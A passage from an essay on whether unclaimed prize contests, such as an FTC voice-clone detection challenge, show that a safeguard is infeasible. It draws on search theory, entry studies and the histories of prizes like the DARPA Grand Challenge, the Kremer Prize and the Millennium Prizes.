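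The failure of one approach can raise our estimate that the others will work. The standard bandit model has only one project, so failures make the searcher more and more pessimistic until the search ends. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) considers a searcher with infinitely many different projects. Losing faith in one project makes this searcher more hopeful about those not yet tried, and the search may never stop. For example, someone might be certain that exactly one of three approaches works and give each a probability of one third. If the first proves hopeless, the probability for each of the other two rises to one half.

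That person assumes from the start that a solution exists, whereas a sponsor who uses a prize to test feasibility is trying to find out whether one does. Still, the example shows why we shouldn't read a failure too broadly. If every detector in the FTC's contest had failed, that would have been decent evidence against learning from known fakes, but very little against certifying genuine speech with a throat sensor, as OriginStory proposed. To draw a conclusion about protection in general, a sponsor needs to know what the entrants tried as well as how many there were.

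### Secrecy, sharing and the length of the search

A sponsor can also change how much contestants search without changing the prize. Halac and colleagues look for the contest most likely to produce a success. They show that, for a given starting estimate of feasibility, a higher probability of success always goes with a lower estimate after failure, because more work makes success more likely and failure stronger evidence against feasibility. Within their model, then, a sponsor who wants a solution and one who wants an informative failure should run the same contest.

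Free-riding is the obvious obstacle to a long search. Keller and colleagues study players who can watch one another's results and all learn from any breakthrough, so each would prefer that others do the exploring. Suppose that the risky option, if good, pays twice as much as the safe one, and that players discount the future at a rate equal to λ. Ten cooperating players would continue until their estimated probability that the risky option is good fell to 0.08. If they all follow the same self-interested strategy, they stop at 0.33, as a single player would. Heidhues, Rady and Strack find in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* that the search still ends at the single player's threshold when a mediator helps the players coordinate.

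Phone companies may be in a similar position if any of them could adopt a detector that another paid to develop. A prize that goes entirely to the first entrant to succeed removes the temptation to wait, because the losers get nothing from a rival's breakthrough. But an entrant's failures still discourage rivals who can see them.

Halac and colleagues found that a sponsor can sometimes reduce this discouragement by hiding all results until the deadline and then splitting the prize equally among everyone who succeeded. Neither change works alone. If the sponsor hides results but pays only the first entrant to succeed, entrants worry that somebody has already won. If it shares the prize but announces results as they come in, entrants may wait for others to show that the goal is feasible.

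With both changes, an entrant who has failed so far has a reason to continue. The rivals may have failed too, in which case the goal looks doubtful but the whole prize remains. If one of them has succeeded, the goal is certainly feasible and the entrant can still win a share of the prize.

Hiding results and sharing the prize equally can make failure much more informative. In the $10 million prize example, with λ = 0.01, a monthly cost of $15,000 and a starting estimate of 0.5, entrants in a public winner-takes-all contest give up after 173 person-months in total, however many they are. The sponsor's estimate is then 0.15. With hidden results and equal shares, two entrants would each work for about 120 months, for a total of 241 person-months, and if both failed the sponsor's estimate would fall to 0.08. Each entrant would know only about their own failure, so their estimate would still be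 0.23. Five entrants would work about 298 person-months in total, and if they all failed the sponsor's estimate would be 0.05.

A drawback of such a contest is that some entrants keep working after somebody has solved the problem. It also stops being the better choice when the shares become too small. Halac and colleagues prove that, among a broad class of contests, hiding successes and sharing the prize is best if λW/N is greater than c, where N is the number of entrants. The public contest is best if λW/2 is less than c. If neither condition holds, the sponsor should wait to announce successes until a certain number of entrants have succeeded. In one of their examples, the chance of success peaks with three entrants and declines as more join.

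When λW/N is greater than c, a successful entrant that broke the secrecy and announced its success to scare off rivals would instead encourage them to go after their shares, because the news would prove to them that the goal is feasible.

The poker-chip experiment supports secrecy even more strongly than the theory does. When 75 per cent of the chips in a good bag were green, two public failures were strong evidence of a bad bag, and few participants in the winner-takes-all contest drew again. With hidden results and a shared prize, the rate of second attempts was about 60 percentage points higher. Hiding results in the winner-takes-all contest also led to many more second attempts, although the theory predicted none. Seeing somebody else fail may have discouraged participants, or they may not have fully considered that their rival might already have won.

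Many real goals have intermediate steps. The Netflix Prize offered $1 million for a 10 per cent improvement in the company's film recommendations, and its first progress prize required a 1 per cent improvement. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir) models a two-stage race between two entrants. The first stage may be impossible, but if it can be done, so can the second. News that one entrant has finished the first stage therefore encourages the other by proving that the goal is attainable, but also discourages them by showing that they are behind.

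When the sponsor announces progress immediately, the entrants follow the same kind of stopping rule as in the single-stage contest. The prize W in the formula becomes the award for the first stage plus the expected value of continuing to the second. As before, both entrants grow pessimistic when they hear of no progress, and they quit early. If the sponsor keeps progress secret and offers only a final prize, the entrants search longer and one of them is more likely to finish. But one entrant may drop out without knowing that the other has already shown the goal to be feasible, so a successful contest takes longer.

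Bimpikis and colleagues propose a compromise in which the sponsor says nothing until a chosen date, then reveals any progress and pays an award for the first stage to whoever has completed it. If expected spending is the same and the final award is large enough to keep the slower entrant competing, entrants keep trying longer than they do with immediate announcements. The compromise also serves the sponsor better than a single final prize when the second stage is very slow and the goal looked doubtful enough at the start.

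A voice detector would fit this model imperfectly. A team might complete the first stage by recognising unfamiliar voice clones in clean recordings, but it could still be impossible to complete the second by making the detector work during phone calls. The sponsor would therefore need a separate estimate of feasibility for each stage. If someone won the first award and nobody won the second, the sponsor would at least know which part of the problem the entrants had failed to solve.

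## Who enters prize contests, and who stays away?

The calculations so far assumed that a month of work counts equally whichever competent person does it. But the people who enter a contest may differ from those who could have solved the problem, and this selection effect can matter more than the total amount of work. Suppose the probability that a voice detector is feasible is 0.50, and that a team capable of building one would succeed nine times in ten if it entered. A null result then lowers the estimate to 0.09 if such a team is certain to enter, but only to 0.42 if there is a 30 per cent chance that one enters.

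A sponsor who overlooks capable people who did not enter will therefore be too pessimistic about feasibility after a failed contest. But contests also attract people no sponsor would have thought to ask, and entrants often work harder than the money alone would justify, so a failure is more informative than it would otherwise be.

### What brings people in

The richest evidence on entry comes from the farm machinery competitions at the Royal Agricultural Society of England's annual shows. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied the shows from 1839 to 1939, at which 15,032 inventions competed and judges made 1,986 awards. The Society announced its prizes a year ahead, so the researchers could measure how entry in each class of machine changed with the prizes offered. Doubling the prize money raised the number of entrants by about 7 per cent, and an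 extra medal raised it by 12 per cent. Doubling the number of cash prizes without changing their average value increased entry by 23 per cent, while making each prize larger slightly reduced it.

The cash prize was only about a third of the sale price of a single winning machine. In 1848 manufacturers complained that even winners did not recover their expenses. They kept entering partly because the Society's approval was good advertising.

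The Society may have offered more prizes in fields that were already flourishing, which would make the prizes look more effective than they were. The best evidence therefore comes from 1856 to 1872, when it rotated the prize categories on a fixed three-year cycle. In those years, an extra gold medal was associated with 12 to 16 per cent more patents in the field, and doubling the prize money with less than 1 per cent more. Over the whole century, however, neither medals nor money had a detectable effect on patents. The Society announced only 16 gold medals in the years studied, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

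Brunt and colleagues also looked at inventors who patented farm machinery but never entered the competitions. During the rotation years, an extra gold medal was associated with 36 per cent more patents from these inventors, counting only patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them. Even inventors who stayed out apparently learned from the prize list where the demand was. A sponsor who counts only entries will miss these outsiders' efforts. If they fail too, more effort lies behind a null result than the sponsor knows about. If one of them succeeds and sells the product without entering, the sponsor may announce that nobody could do it. Checking patents and products on the market would help the sponsor tell these cases apart.

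Researchers disagree about whether cash or prestige is better at attracting entrants. Kudymowa and colleagues reviewed six studies and found mixed results, though most favoured prestige. One of these, by Fiona Murray and co-authors, used observation, interviews and surveys to examine the Progressive Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for highly fuel-efficient cars. Such evidence can explain why teams entered, but is much less useful for learning why others did not.

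The review recommends spending on prestige and visibility rather than on a very large cash prize. I would be cautious about applying this to AI safeguards, because prestige often attracts entrants by leading to money. A medal helped a manufacturer sell ploughs. A high rating on TopCoder, a platform for programming contests, can help a programmer get an interview at Google or Microsoft. If nobody wants to buy a safeguard, a medal for building one is worth less, so the prize has to offer more cash.

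Entrants can benefit in other ways too. Scientists who took part in a 2005 driverless-vehicle race run by DARPA, the US military research agency, had 31 per cent more co-authors a year over the following decade than comparable scientists who did not, according to a dissertation that Kudymowa and colleagues describe. People who enter for such benefits may search for longer than the stopping rule predicts from the cash alone.

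### More entrants, or different ones?

The Voice Cloning Challenge drew dozens of submissions, but how much a large field adds to a search depends on the problem.

TopCoder divides programmers into groups of up to 20, who get 75 minutes to solve the same set of problems. Some people sign up but don't appear, so group sizes vary more or less by chance. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, used this variation to study 9,661 contests covering 645 problems. They compared problems from one branch of programming or mathematics with problems that combined several branches, for which the best approach was less obvious.

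| Effect of one more rival | Problems from one branch | Problems combining several |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | −8.1 points | −2.3 points |
| Best score | −5.5 points | +2.2 points |

An extra rival discourages everyone a little but also adds another attempt at the problem. On routine problems the discouragement outweighs the extra attempt and even the best score falls, while on unfamiliar problems the best score rises. This suggests that a sponsor looking for a new kind of safeguard should welcome a large field. It also qualifies the earlier theoretical result that the number of entrants doesn't affect the total amount of search, which assumed that entrants were interchangeable.

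Every TopCoder problem has a solution, so a failure to solve one doesn't show that it is infeasible. Of the 338 elite programmers who opened a problem about a three-a-side basketball game, only 47 solved it. If each had the same independent chance of solving it, a contest among five of them would have ended without a solution almost half the time.

It is less clear whether a large field discourages the strongest entrants. An influential model predicted that everyone would try less hard as rivals joined. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an error in that model and shows that some highly expert entrants may try harder, because a larger field raises the score they expect to need to win. In the TopCoder data, however, scores near the top fell more than scores in the middle. Boudreau and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect the points system, under which weak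 entrants already score close to zero. Their contests also lasted 75 minutes, so the results cannot show whether many rivals would discourage a team from spending a year and its savings on a detector.

The strongest argument for prizes as a test of feasibility is that the extra entrants they attract include people from outside the field. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) examined 166 scientific problems that the laboratories of 26 firms had been unable to solve. The company InnoCentive posted them to a network of up to 80,000 scientists. More than 12,000 expressed interest, and they solved about 30 per cent of the problems. Entrants were more likely to win the further they judged their own expertise to be from the problem's field. Women also did significantly better than men, which the researchers attribute to women's position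 outside the scientific establishment.

A grant panel would probably have missed many of these people. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser on the longitude prize, insisted that only astronomy could provide the answer, but the practical solution was a clock built by John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker. People from different fields are less likely to fail for the same reason, so if a contest reaches them and they all fail, that is stronger evidence of infeasibility than the same number of failures within one discipline.

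But the InnoCentive results don't show that a typical physicist is better at chemistry than a typical chemist. Outsiders presumably submitted mainly when they thought they had an answer. The firms' own specialists had also already failed, so the remaining problems were ones on which the usual methods had not worked. (Lakhani joined InnoCentive's scientific advisory board after the analysis.)

Outsiders can also work only on problems for which they have the necessary data and tools. Anyone with recordings and a computer can try to build a voice detector, but outsiders may have no access to the model when a safeguard has to operate inside a company's most advanced one. If nobody wins a prize for such a safeguard, the sponsor has learned little about whether the company's own staff could build it.

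### Why a capable solver may not enter

Entrants must finance their own work up front, and the prize often doesn't cover the cost. The 26 teams that competed for the $10 million Ansari X Prize together spent more than $100 million. Lakhani told Xconomy (2009) that in most competitions people spend far more than they can make back. Kudymowa and colleagues guess that entrants in large inducement prizes typically spend two to ten times the purse, though they suspect that researchers have mostly studied successful and well-publicised prizes.

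This spending can make a null result more informative, because a famous prize may prompt much more search than you would expect from its purse. But the need for such spending also favours teams with savings, wealthy backers or corporate sponsors. Kalil warns that most areas of science and technology are unlikely to attract such support. A good team that can't pay its staff for a year will not enter, and its absence makes the goal look harder than it is.

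Better-paid work can keep engineers out of prize contests. An engineer whom AI companies would pay $40,000 a month could earn as much as the FTC's top prize in less than three weeks. The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition, for ways of measuring the safety of AI systems, offered $250,000 in total, or about six months of the same engineer's pay. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which is 400 times SafeBench's total.

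Few people receive such offers, and academics and students may enter for much less. But the people who best understand the most advanced models are often the most expensive to attract. Without them, a contest is more likely to end with no winner even if the mitigation is feasible. This bias towards pessimism grows when the AI industry is booming, which may also be when officials are most worried about misuse.

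The Royal Society of Arts, founded in London in 1754, refused to reward patented inventions and barred winners from patenting theirs. Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, sampled about 2,500 of its awards and found that only 14.8 per cent were for patentable inventions. Inventors with something valuable to sell mostly went elsewhere. In the 1780s a Greenwich carpenter, John Morris, gave up an award of twenty guineas to patent his improved window shutters. When Samuel Clegg patented a profitable gas meter in 1815, the Society could give its gold medal only to someone who had made a small improvement to it.

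Between 1754 and 1782 the Society offered nearly 6,000 premiums and paid about a third of them. It often relisted unclaimed premiums, so there were fewer separate goals. Some premiums went unclaimed because the goal was uneconomic, such as producing saltpetre in England, where the climate was wrong and the materials cost too much. Others were too small for people who already had the answer. One contemporary explained that a prize for ironmaking failed because only the owners of large works could meet its requirements, and they stood to gain far more from the method than from the prize. In 1760 several people applied for a prize for catching rats, but they made their living from their methods, so they would not describe them fully enough to be paid.

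A contest can mislead when the people who know the answer stay out, as happened in the search for a dye called Turkey red. The Society paid for one English method in 1760 and another in 1764, and neither worked well. These entries were poor evidence about whether the dye was feasible, because French dyers already had a good method. Two of them, from Rouen, offered to reveal it in 1781 and eventually received £2,500 from Parliament.

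Khan concludes that prizes did little for British industrialisation, whereas Brunt and colleagues are much more positive about the agricultural shows. Their conclusions may differ partly because the agricultural society let inventors keep their patents, so they could enter without giving up their most valuable asset. Khan's statistical evidence is that medals tended to go to fields that later produced fewer patents, but she acknowledges that this could have other causes.

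Makers of voice detectors have another reason for secrecy, because a published description could help fraudsters evade the detector. A contest that requires full disclosure may therefore lose some of the entries most likely to work outside the laboratory.

Distrust of the judges can keep people out of prize contests. The Royal Society of Arts faced persistent accusations, some from its own members, that personal influence decided its awards. Khan reports that the time and expense of applying also deterred people without connections. Losing these people especially weakens a prize as a test of feasibility, because they include the outsiders an open contest is meant to reach. Harrison's long dispute over the longitude money is unlikely to have encouraged them.

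Judges can earn trust by testing entries openly and with a fixed method. At the agricultural shows, engineers timed ploughs and measured the force needed to pull them, then published detailed reports. Established manufacturers complained about competition from newcomers, which suggests newcomers thought they had a chance. By contrast, the FTC reserved the right to withhold any prize at its sole discretion, which gave a sceptical team little reason to trust the outcome.

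**Eligibility and publicity.** Rules such as the FTC's, which excluded foreign teams and offered no money to larger organisations, also make a null result too pessimistic about feasibility. This bias is the easiest to correct for, because the sponsor knows whom it excluded. The sponsor is less likely to know who never heard about the contest. An expert on cultural prizes quoted by Kudymowa and colleagues estimates that a $50,000 prize can cost $500,000 a year to run, including publicity and administration. A sponsor who spends nearly the whole budget on the prize money may therefore fail to reach the people best placed to compete.

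### Staying away on purpose

Everyone described so far might enter if the terms were better. A company might also stay away because of what the government would do if the company succeeded.

Imagine that officials plan to make a safeguard compulsory as soon as anybody shows that it works. A company that sells voice cloning could win a prize W and earn a profit S from selling the safeguard to others, but the mandate would cost it M. On money alone, it should demonstrate the safeguard only if

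W + S > M

Suppose a company has no plans to sell a safeguard and expects that winning the prize would lead to a mandate costing it $50 million. It won't enter for a $10 million prize, even if it already has a working version. If nobody wins, the result would then be evidence about the company's incentives more than about the technology.

A specialist such as Pindrop has the opposite incentive, because a mandate would bring it customers. Strategic absence should therefore matter little unless only the regulated companies can build the safeguard. Marking synthetic speech as it is generated, for example, requires the generator's maker to cooperate.

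The FTC's warning created the reverse incentive, because it linked limits on voice cloning to the contest's failure. Companies that sell cloning would gain from any success, real or apparent, so they would have reason to submit weak ideas with confident descriptions or to praise other people's entries. That raises the risk of a false win, though a null result would be more convincing because even the companies with the most to lose would have failed to produce anything persuasive. The effect may be small if each company leaves the work to the others, since limits would apply to all of them. There is no sign that the warning influenced the Voice Cloning Challenge this way, and none of the four winning ideas came from a company known mainly for selling cloned voices.

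New Jersey's smart gun law shows what can happen when success triggers a mandate. A smart gun is a handgun designed to fire only for an authorised user. Under the law, passed in 2002, the first retail sale of a smart gun anywhere in the United States would start a countdown of about three years, after which the only handguns New Jersey dealers could sell would be smart guns. Supporters hoped that a guaranteed market would encourage manufacturers to develop them.

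By 2014 the German company Armatix was ready to sell a smart pistol that fired only when close to a matching wristwatch. Gun owners who opposed New Jersey's mandate realised that a single sale could trigger it, and they directed their anger at the shops. A Maryland dealer dropped his plan to stock the pistol after receiving death threats, and a California shop also backed away. The law's sponsor, State Senator Loretta Weinberg, came to see the mandate as an obstacle. In 2019 New Jersey replaced it with a requirement that dealers stock at least one smart gun once a state commission had approved a model.

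An official who judged the feasibility of smart guns in 2014 by what American gun shops sold would have been misled. Armatix had a product and was trying to sell it, but pressure from opponents of the threatened mandate helped keep it off the shelves. The case is therefore better evidence that a trigger can suppress a demonstration than that manufacturers will hide what they can do. Smart guns might have sold poorly even without the law, because many gun owners doubted that the electronics would work in an emergency.

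## What did unclaimed prizes of the past turn out to mean?

Sponsors have been closing prizes without a winner for centuries, and what later became of the goals is the nearest thing to a direct test of the FTC's inference. The test can show that a goal was feasible in at least some sense, if somebody eventually reaches it, but it can't show that a goal is impossible, because one that nobody has reached may just be slow. Even so, most of the best-known unclaimed prizes turned out to be poor guides to what people could build.

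| Prize | Goal | Top sum | Years without a winner | What happened to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA Grand Challenge | Driverless desert crossing | $1 million | 2004 | Five vehicles finished in 2005 |
| Google Lunar X Prize | Private Moon landing and 500-metre drive | $20 million | 2007–2018 | Private landings from 2024, mostly on NASA's money |
| Archon Genomics X Prize | Fast, cheap, accurate sequencing of 100 genomes | $10 million | 2006–2013 | Sponsor cancelled as prices fell |
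| Kremer Prize | Human-powered flight around a set course | £50,000 | 1959–1977 | Won |
| Millennium Prize, Riemann hypothesis | Mathematical proof | $1 million | 2000–2026 | Proved; no award yet |
| Virgin Earth Challenge | Viable removal of greenhouse gases | $25 million | 2007–2019 | Works at small scale |
| Rockefeller prize | Cheap, rapid test for two infections | $1 million | 1994–1999 | Rapid tests exist, but not cheap ones |
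| NASA tether challenges | Much stronger tether | $2 million | 2005–2011 | Apparently still out of reach |

### Solved soon afterwards

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started, but none finished. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that one hit a fence, some never moved, and the best covered about seven miles.

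As a test of feasibility, the 2004 race gave good reason for pessimism. More than 100 teams had applied, the finalists all faced the same course, and the leader completed 5 per cent of it. Less than 19 months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. Stanford University's car won $2 million with a time of 6 hours and 53 minutes. Of the 23 finalists, 21 travelled further than the 2004 leader had.

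The prize in DARPA's 2004 race probably went unclaimed mainly because the deadline was too early. DARPA announced a second race one day after the first, so teams could go straight back to work on what had broken (DARPA 2014). But the agency also doubled the prize, and 160 of the 195 teams that applied for the second race were new. Stanford, which won, was a newcomer, while the vehicles in second and third place came from Carnegie Mellon, whose entry had led in 2004. Because teams had more time, the prize was larger and new teams entered, nobody can say how much each change contributed to the second race's success.

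The success could also mislead an official, because crossing an empty desert was a much easier test of feasibility than fighting a war. Congress had set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, and the armed forces fell far short of it.

Sometimes the criterion made a near-success look like a failure. In 1910 the newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst offered $50,000 for the first flight across the United States in under 30 days, and the offer lapsed the next year. Calbraith Rodgers completed the crossing in November 1911, after 49 days and many crashes. Nobody had met Hearst's criterion, but Rodgers's flight showed that a faster crossing mainly needed a more reliable aeroplane.

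### Solved with other people's money

To win the Google Lunar X Prize, a private team had to land a robot on the Moon, drive it 500 metres and send back pictures. The Soviet Union had driven a rover there in 1970, so the task was known to be possible in principle, but it was unclear whether a team could do it almost entirely on private money. The organisers extended the deadline several times, then announced in January 2018 that no team would launch by the final deadline that March.

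SpaceIL, an Israeli finalist, carried on and crashed a lander in April 2019 after spending about $100 million, five times the top prize. The American company Intuitive Machines made the first private soft landing in February 2024, though its craft tipped over, and Firefly Aerospace landed upright in March 2025. NASA had paid each company more than $100 million to carry its instruments. Neither mission would have won the prize, because neither lander attempted the 500-metre drive and the rules capped government funding at 10 per cent.

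Robert Bigelow, a hotel owner who wanted customers for his inflatable space stations, made a similar mistake about price. In 2004 he offered $50 million for a privately developed capsule that could carry five people into orbit, and the offer expired unclaimed in 2010. SpaceX first flew astronauts in 2020, after NASA had awarded it a contract worth up to $2.6 billion. Both unclaimed prizes fit the view that a sponsor who gets no winner learns mainly that the prize was too small. They were also reasonable warnings about what private teams could afford by the deadline.

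The $10 million Archon Genomics X Prize was too small to attract many teams because the market for sequencing paid so well. The organisers offered the prize in 2006 and cancelled it in 2013, shortly before the competition was due to begin, with only two teams registered. Meanwhile, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from millions of dollars to under $10,000 as companies competed to sell machines to laboratories and hospitals. Nobody had yet shown that they met the prize's full standard of accuracy and price. But someone who judged progress by the number of entrants would have missed that sequencing was advancing faster than almost any other technology.

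### Solved after decades

In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for an aircraft, powered only by its pilot, that could fly a figure of eight around two markers half a mile apart. Students in Southampton got a human-powered aircraft off the ground within two years, but turning was much harder. Kremer later opened the prize to foreigners and raised it to £50,000, about $520,000 in 2022 money according to AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022). The American engineer Paul MacCready won it in August 1977, about a year after he started.

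Earlier teams had mostly built refined wooden aircraft that took months to repair after a crash. MacCready used aluminium tubing, wire and plastic film to build an enormous, slow aircraft that his team could often repair within a day. Most of these materials were already on sale in 1959, so the goal was probably feasible throughout the 18 years of failure. The failures were weaker evidence of infeasibility than their number suggests, because so many teams used a similar approach. The original prize sum and the restriction on nationality also contributed to the delay. MacCready said he became interested because the enlarged prize roughly matched his $100,000 debt.

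A failure can look much more informative than Kremer's and still mislead. Windham's 1999 survey of prizes includes an offer of about $1.6 million for a computer program that could beat a professional at the board game Go. The sponsors also paid smaller sums for programs that beat young amateurs after being given a head start, to measure how far programs had come. When the offer expired in 2000, no program had won with a handicap of nine stones, which is a huge advantage, and the top prize looked many decades away. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional without a handicap in October 2015, using deep neural networks, which had played little part in the earlier programs. The smaller prizes had measured the state of the art accurately, but they could not show how soon a better method would arrive.

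The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, had gone unsolved for far longer. In May 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for settling it and six other problems, with no time limit. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a formally verified proof found with the company's models.

By 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis had gone 26 years without a winner. Mathematicians lacked adequate tools, and more money would probably have made little difference. They had been trying to prove the hypothesis for 140 years before the Institute offered the prize. The Institute describes its prizes as a way to draw attention to deep problems and recognise historic achievements.

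The prize is still unclaimed, even though somebody has reached the goal. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance among mathematicians, so the Institute cannot pay before late 2028. The Institute defends the delay in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), which calls for human understanding of the proof as well as correctness.

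Winners can also decline a prize. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved another of the seven problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the computing cost at least $10 million, ten times the prize, and that OpenAI will not seek the money. Grigori Perelman had already refused the award for a third problem, the Poincaré conjecture. At least three of the seven problems now have solutions, but nobody has collected any of the prize money.

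Sometimes nobody notices a solution. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, some with cash rewards, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved". Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that some of these had been solved years earlier and only then rediscovered or verified.

### Never awarded

In 2007 the entrepreneur Richard Branson offered $25 million for a commercially viable way to permanently remove enough greenhouse gas from the atmosphere to help limit global warming. His company, Virgin, shortlisted 11 teams in 2011 but paid none of them, and it took the contest's website offline in 2019.

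The "commercially viable" criterion was arguably the main problem. Capturing carbon dioxide from air was already possible, but very few customers would pay for it, so meeting the criterion depended as much on climate policy as on engineering. Climeworks, one of the finalists, has since built plants in Iceland and sells removal by the tonne.

In 2021, the Musk Foundation funded a $100 million carbon removal prize, which had an easier target and more money than Branson's. Finalists had to remove 1,000 tonnes in a year and make a credible case for expanding. Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed rock on farmland, won $50 million in April 2025. This shows that removal works at a small scale, but the scale Branson wanted remains unproven. Someone who thinks large-scale removal will always cost too much can still cite Branson's prize as evidence.

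In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia that was cheap, fast, accurate and simple enough for clinics in poor countries. The offer expired unclaimed in 1999. One explanation is that $1 million was far too little to develop and trial a medical test whose main buyers had hardly any money. Another is that the specification combined too many requirements. Later history gives some support to both. It took about three decades to combine speed, accuracy and simplicity in one test. In March 2025 American regulators authorised a home test that detects both infections in women in about half an hour, but it is a consumer product for a rich country and is still not cheap.

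The NASA tether challenges are the best candidate here for a prize that went unclaimed because of a real technical barrier. From 2005, NASA and the Spaceward Foundation, which promoted space elevators, offered a prize for a tether about 50 per cent stronger for its weight than the best on the market. The prize eventually rose to $2 million, but nobody had won it by 2011. In a related contest, for a robot that climbs a cable using power beamed from the ground, the company LaserMotive won $900,000 in 2009, so the organisers could attract good entrants and recognise a success.

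The prize was small by the standards of materials research, but a much stronger fibre would have been very valuable to makers of aircraft, ropes and body armour, so people had ample reason to look for one anyway. Fifteen years later, no fibre that clearly beats the standard seems to be on sale. Even in this case, it would be too strong to call the goal infeasible. In 2018, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing reported bundles of carbon nanotubes many times stronger than commercial fibres, but only a few centimetres long, so the barrier was in manufacturing, at least for that material.

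Judges can also refuse to pay for a real solution. In the 1870s the French government offered more than 300,000 francs for a cure for phylloxera, an insect destroying the country's vineyards. Growers ended the crisis by grafting French vines onto resistant American roots. Léo Laliman, an early advocate of the method, applied for the prize, but the government turned him down on the ground that he had prevented the disease, not cured it. Judges of a contest for voice clone detectors could likewise refuse to pay phone companies that made cloned calls harmless by authenticating callers.

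### What lists of prizes can support

The most convenient figures on how often prizes fail come from a table of 18 prizes in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024). Sponsors had awarded 12, partly awarded one and closed two without an award, and three were still open. Excluding the open prizes, the success rate was 80 per cent (12 of 15). The median time from launch to award was three years.

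This is not a useful base rate, because Cuéllar and colleagues chose the 18 as examples while arguing for new prizes worth at least $1 million each. Fifteen of the 18 come from one organisation, XPRIZE. Another row covers more than 300 contests on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. These contests typically reward the best entry, so they almost always pay out. The DARPA Grand Challenge counts as one success, although nobody won its first race. The two outright failures are the Google Lunar and Archon prizes, and neither shows that the goal was infeasible.

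The median of three years also covers only the prizes that somebody won. Slow contests are more likely to still be open or to have closed early, so leaving them out makes success look faster than it is. A longer list of awarded prizes would include the Kremer Prize, which took 18 years to win, and the Wolfskehl Prize for Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 89. The Wolfskehl Prize took so long partly because, as Windham notes, it at first attracted few serious mathematicians and many eager amateurs.

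The AI Impacts dataset is weaker still. Its compilers spent 10 to 12 hours on it and marked it incomplete. None of its eight rows records a prize that closed unclaimed. It lists the Orteig Prize, which Lindbergh won, as a success, but the original five-year offer had lapsed without a serious attempt and Orteig had to renew it. It also lists the British longitude prize as awarded to John Harrison, whereas Windham writes that the Board of Longitude never gave him the prize money.

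Famous successes dominate such lists because books and films about winners such as Lindbergh and Harrison make them easy to find, while unclaimed prizes leave few traces. KEI's *Selected Innovation Prizes and Reward Programs* (2008), a much longer survey, includes a Spanish longitude prize from 1567 and a Dutch one from 1627, as well as code-breaking contests such as the RSA factoring challenge. Neither early longitude prize produced a method that sailors could rely on. A researcher who starts with the British prize of 1714 therefore misses about a century and a half of failure at a goal that turned out to be feasible.

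A fairer method is to take a list that somebody wrote before the outcomes were known and then see what happened. Windham's 1999 survey allows this on a small scale. It describes nine targets that were still open:

- Sponsors have paid for three: the Ansari X Prize in 2004, and prizes for finding prime numbers of a million and of ten million digits.
- Two offers expired in 2000, one for the Go program and one of $250,000 for a cheap private launch of a two-kilogram payload into space.
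- The Loebner Prize for human-like conversation ended without anyone winning its grand prize.
- Three were still unclaimed a quarter of a century later: two for even larger primes and the Feynman Grand Prize for a nanoscale robot arm and computing device.

One third is well below 80 per cent but close to the share of its premiums that the Royal Society of Arts paid out. Nine targets are far too few to give a precise rate, and the two groups of prizes differ in difficulty and in how they were chosen.

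How much an unclaimed prize should lower an estimate of feasibility depends on how often feasible goals win awards. Suppose an official starts with a 0.50 probability that a goal is feasible and assumes that judges never award a prize for an infeasible one. If feasible goals win 80 per cent of the time, an unclaimed prize lowers the estimate to 0.17. If they win only a third of the time, the estimate falls to 0.40. The true rate for feasible goals may be higher than a third, since some of the unclaimed targets may have been infeasible.

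The FTC's inference depends most on the share of unclaimed prizes whose goals really were out of reach, and none of the three lists gives that figure. The cases in this section can't provide it either, because people retell the story of the 2004 desert race for what happened in 2005 and forget contests that failed with no later success. None of the lists includes a prize for an AI safeguard or for alignment, so applying their rates to such a prize assumes that safeguards resemble spacecraft and genome sequencers.

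### When the tools of search improve

Even an accurate historical rate can go out of date quickly. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December 2026, AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the top 100, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

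Someone who had relied on that history at the start of 2026 would have given each problem a less than 1 per cent chance of being solved within a year. Able people had put enormous effort into the problems and failed, but the success rate depended on the tools they had, and it stopped applying when the tools changed.

New tools can raise the chance of producing a detector soon without changing the estimate of whether one is possible at all. In the earlier example of a detector that needs anywhere between 10 and 100,000 person-months of work, 1,000 person-months of failure lowered the estimate of feasibility from 0.50 to 0.33. With the old tools, another 90 person-months have only a 0.6 per cent chance of producing a detector. If new tools make each month of work worth 100 old ones, the same 90 months have a 17 per cent chance, although the estimate of feasibility is still 0.33 when the tools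 arrive. An official deciding about next year's rules mostly needs to know the chance of having a detector soon.

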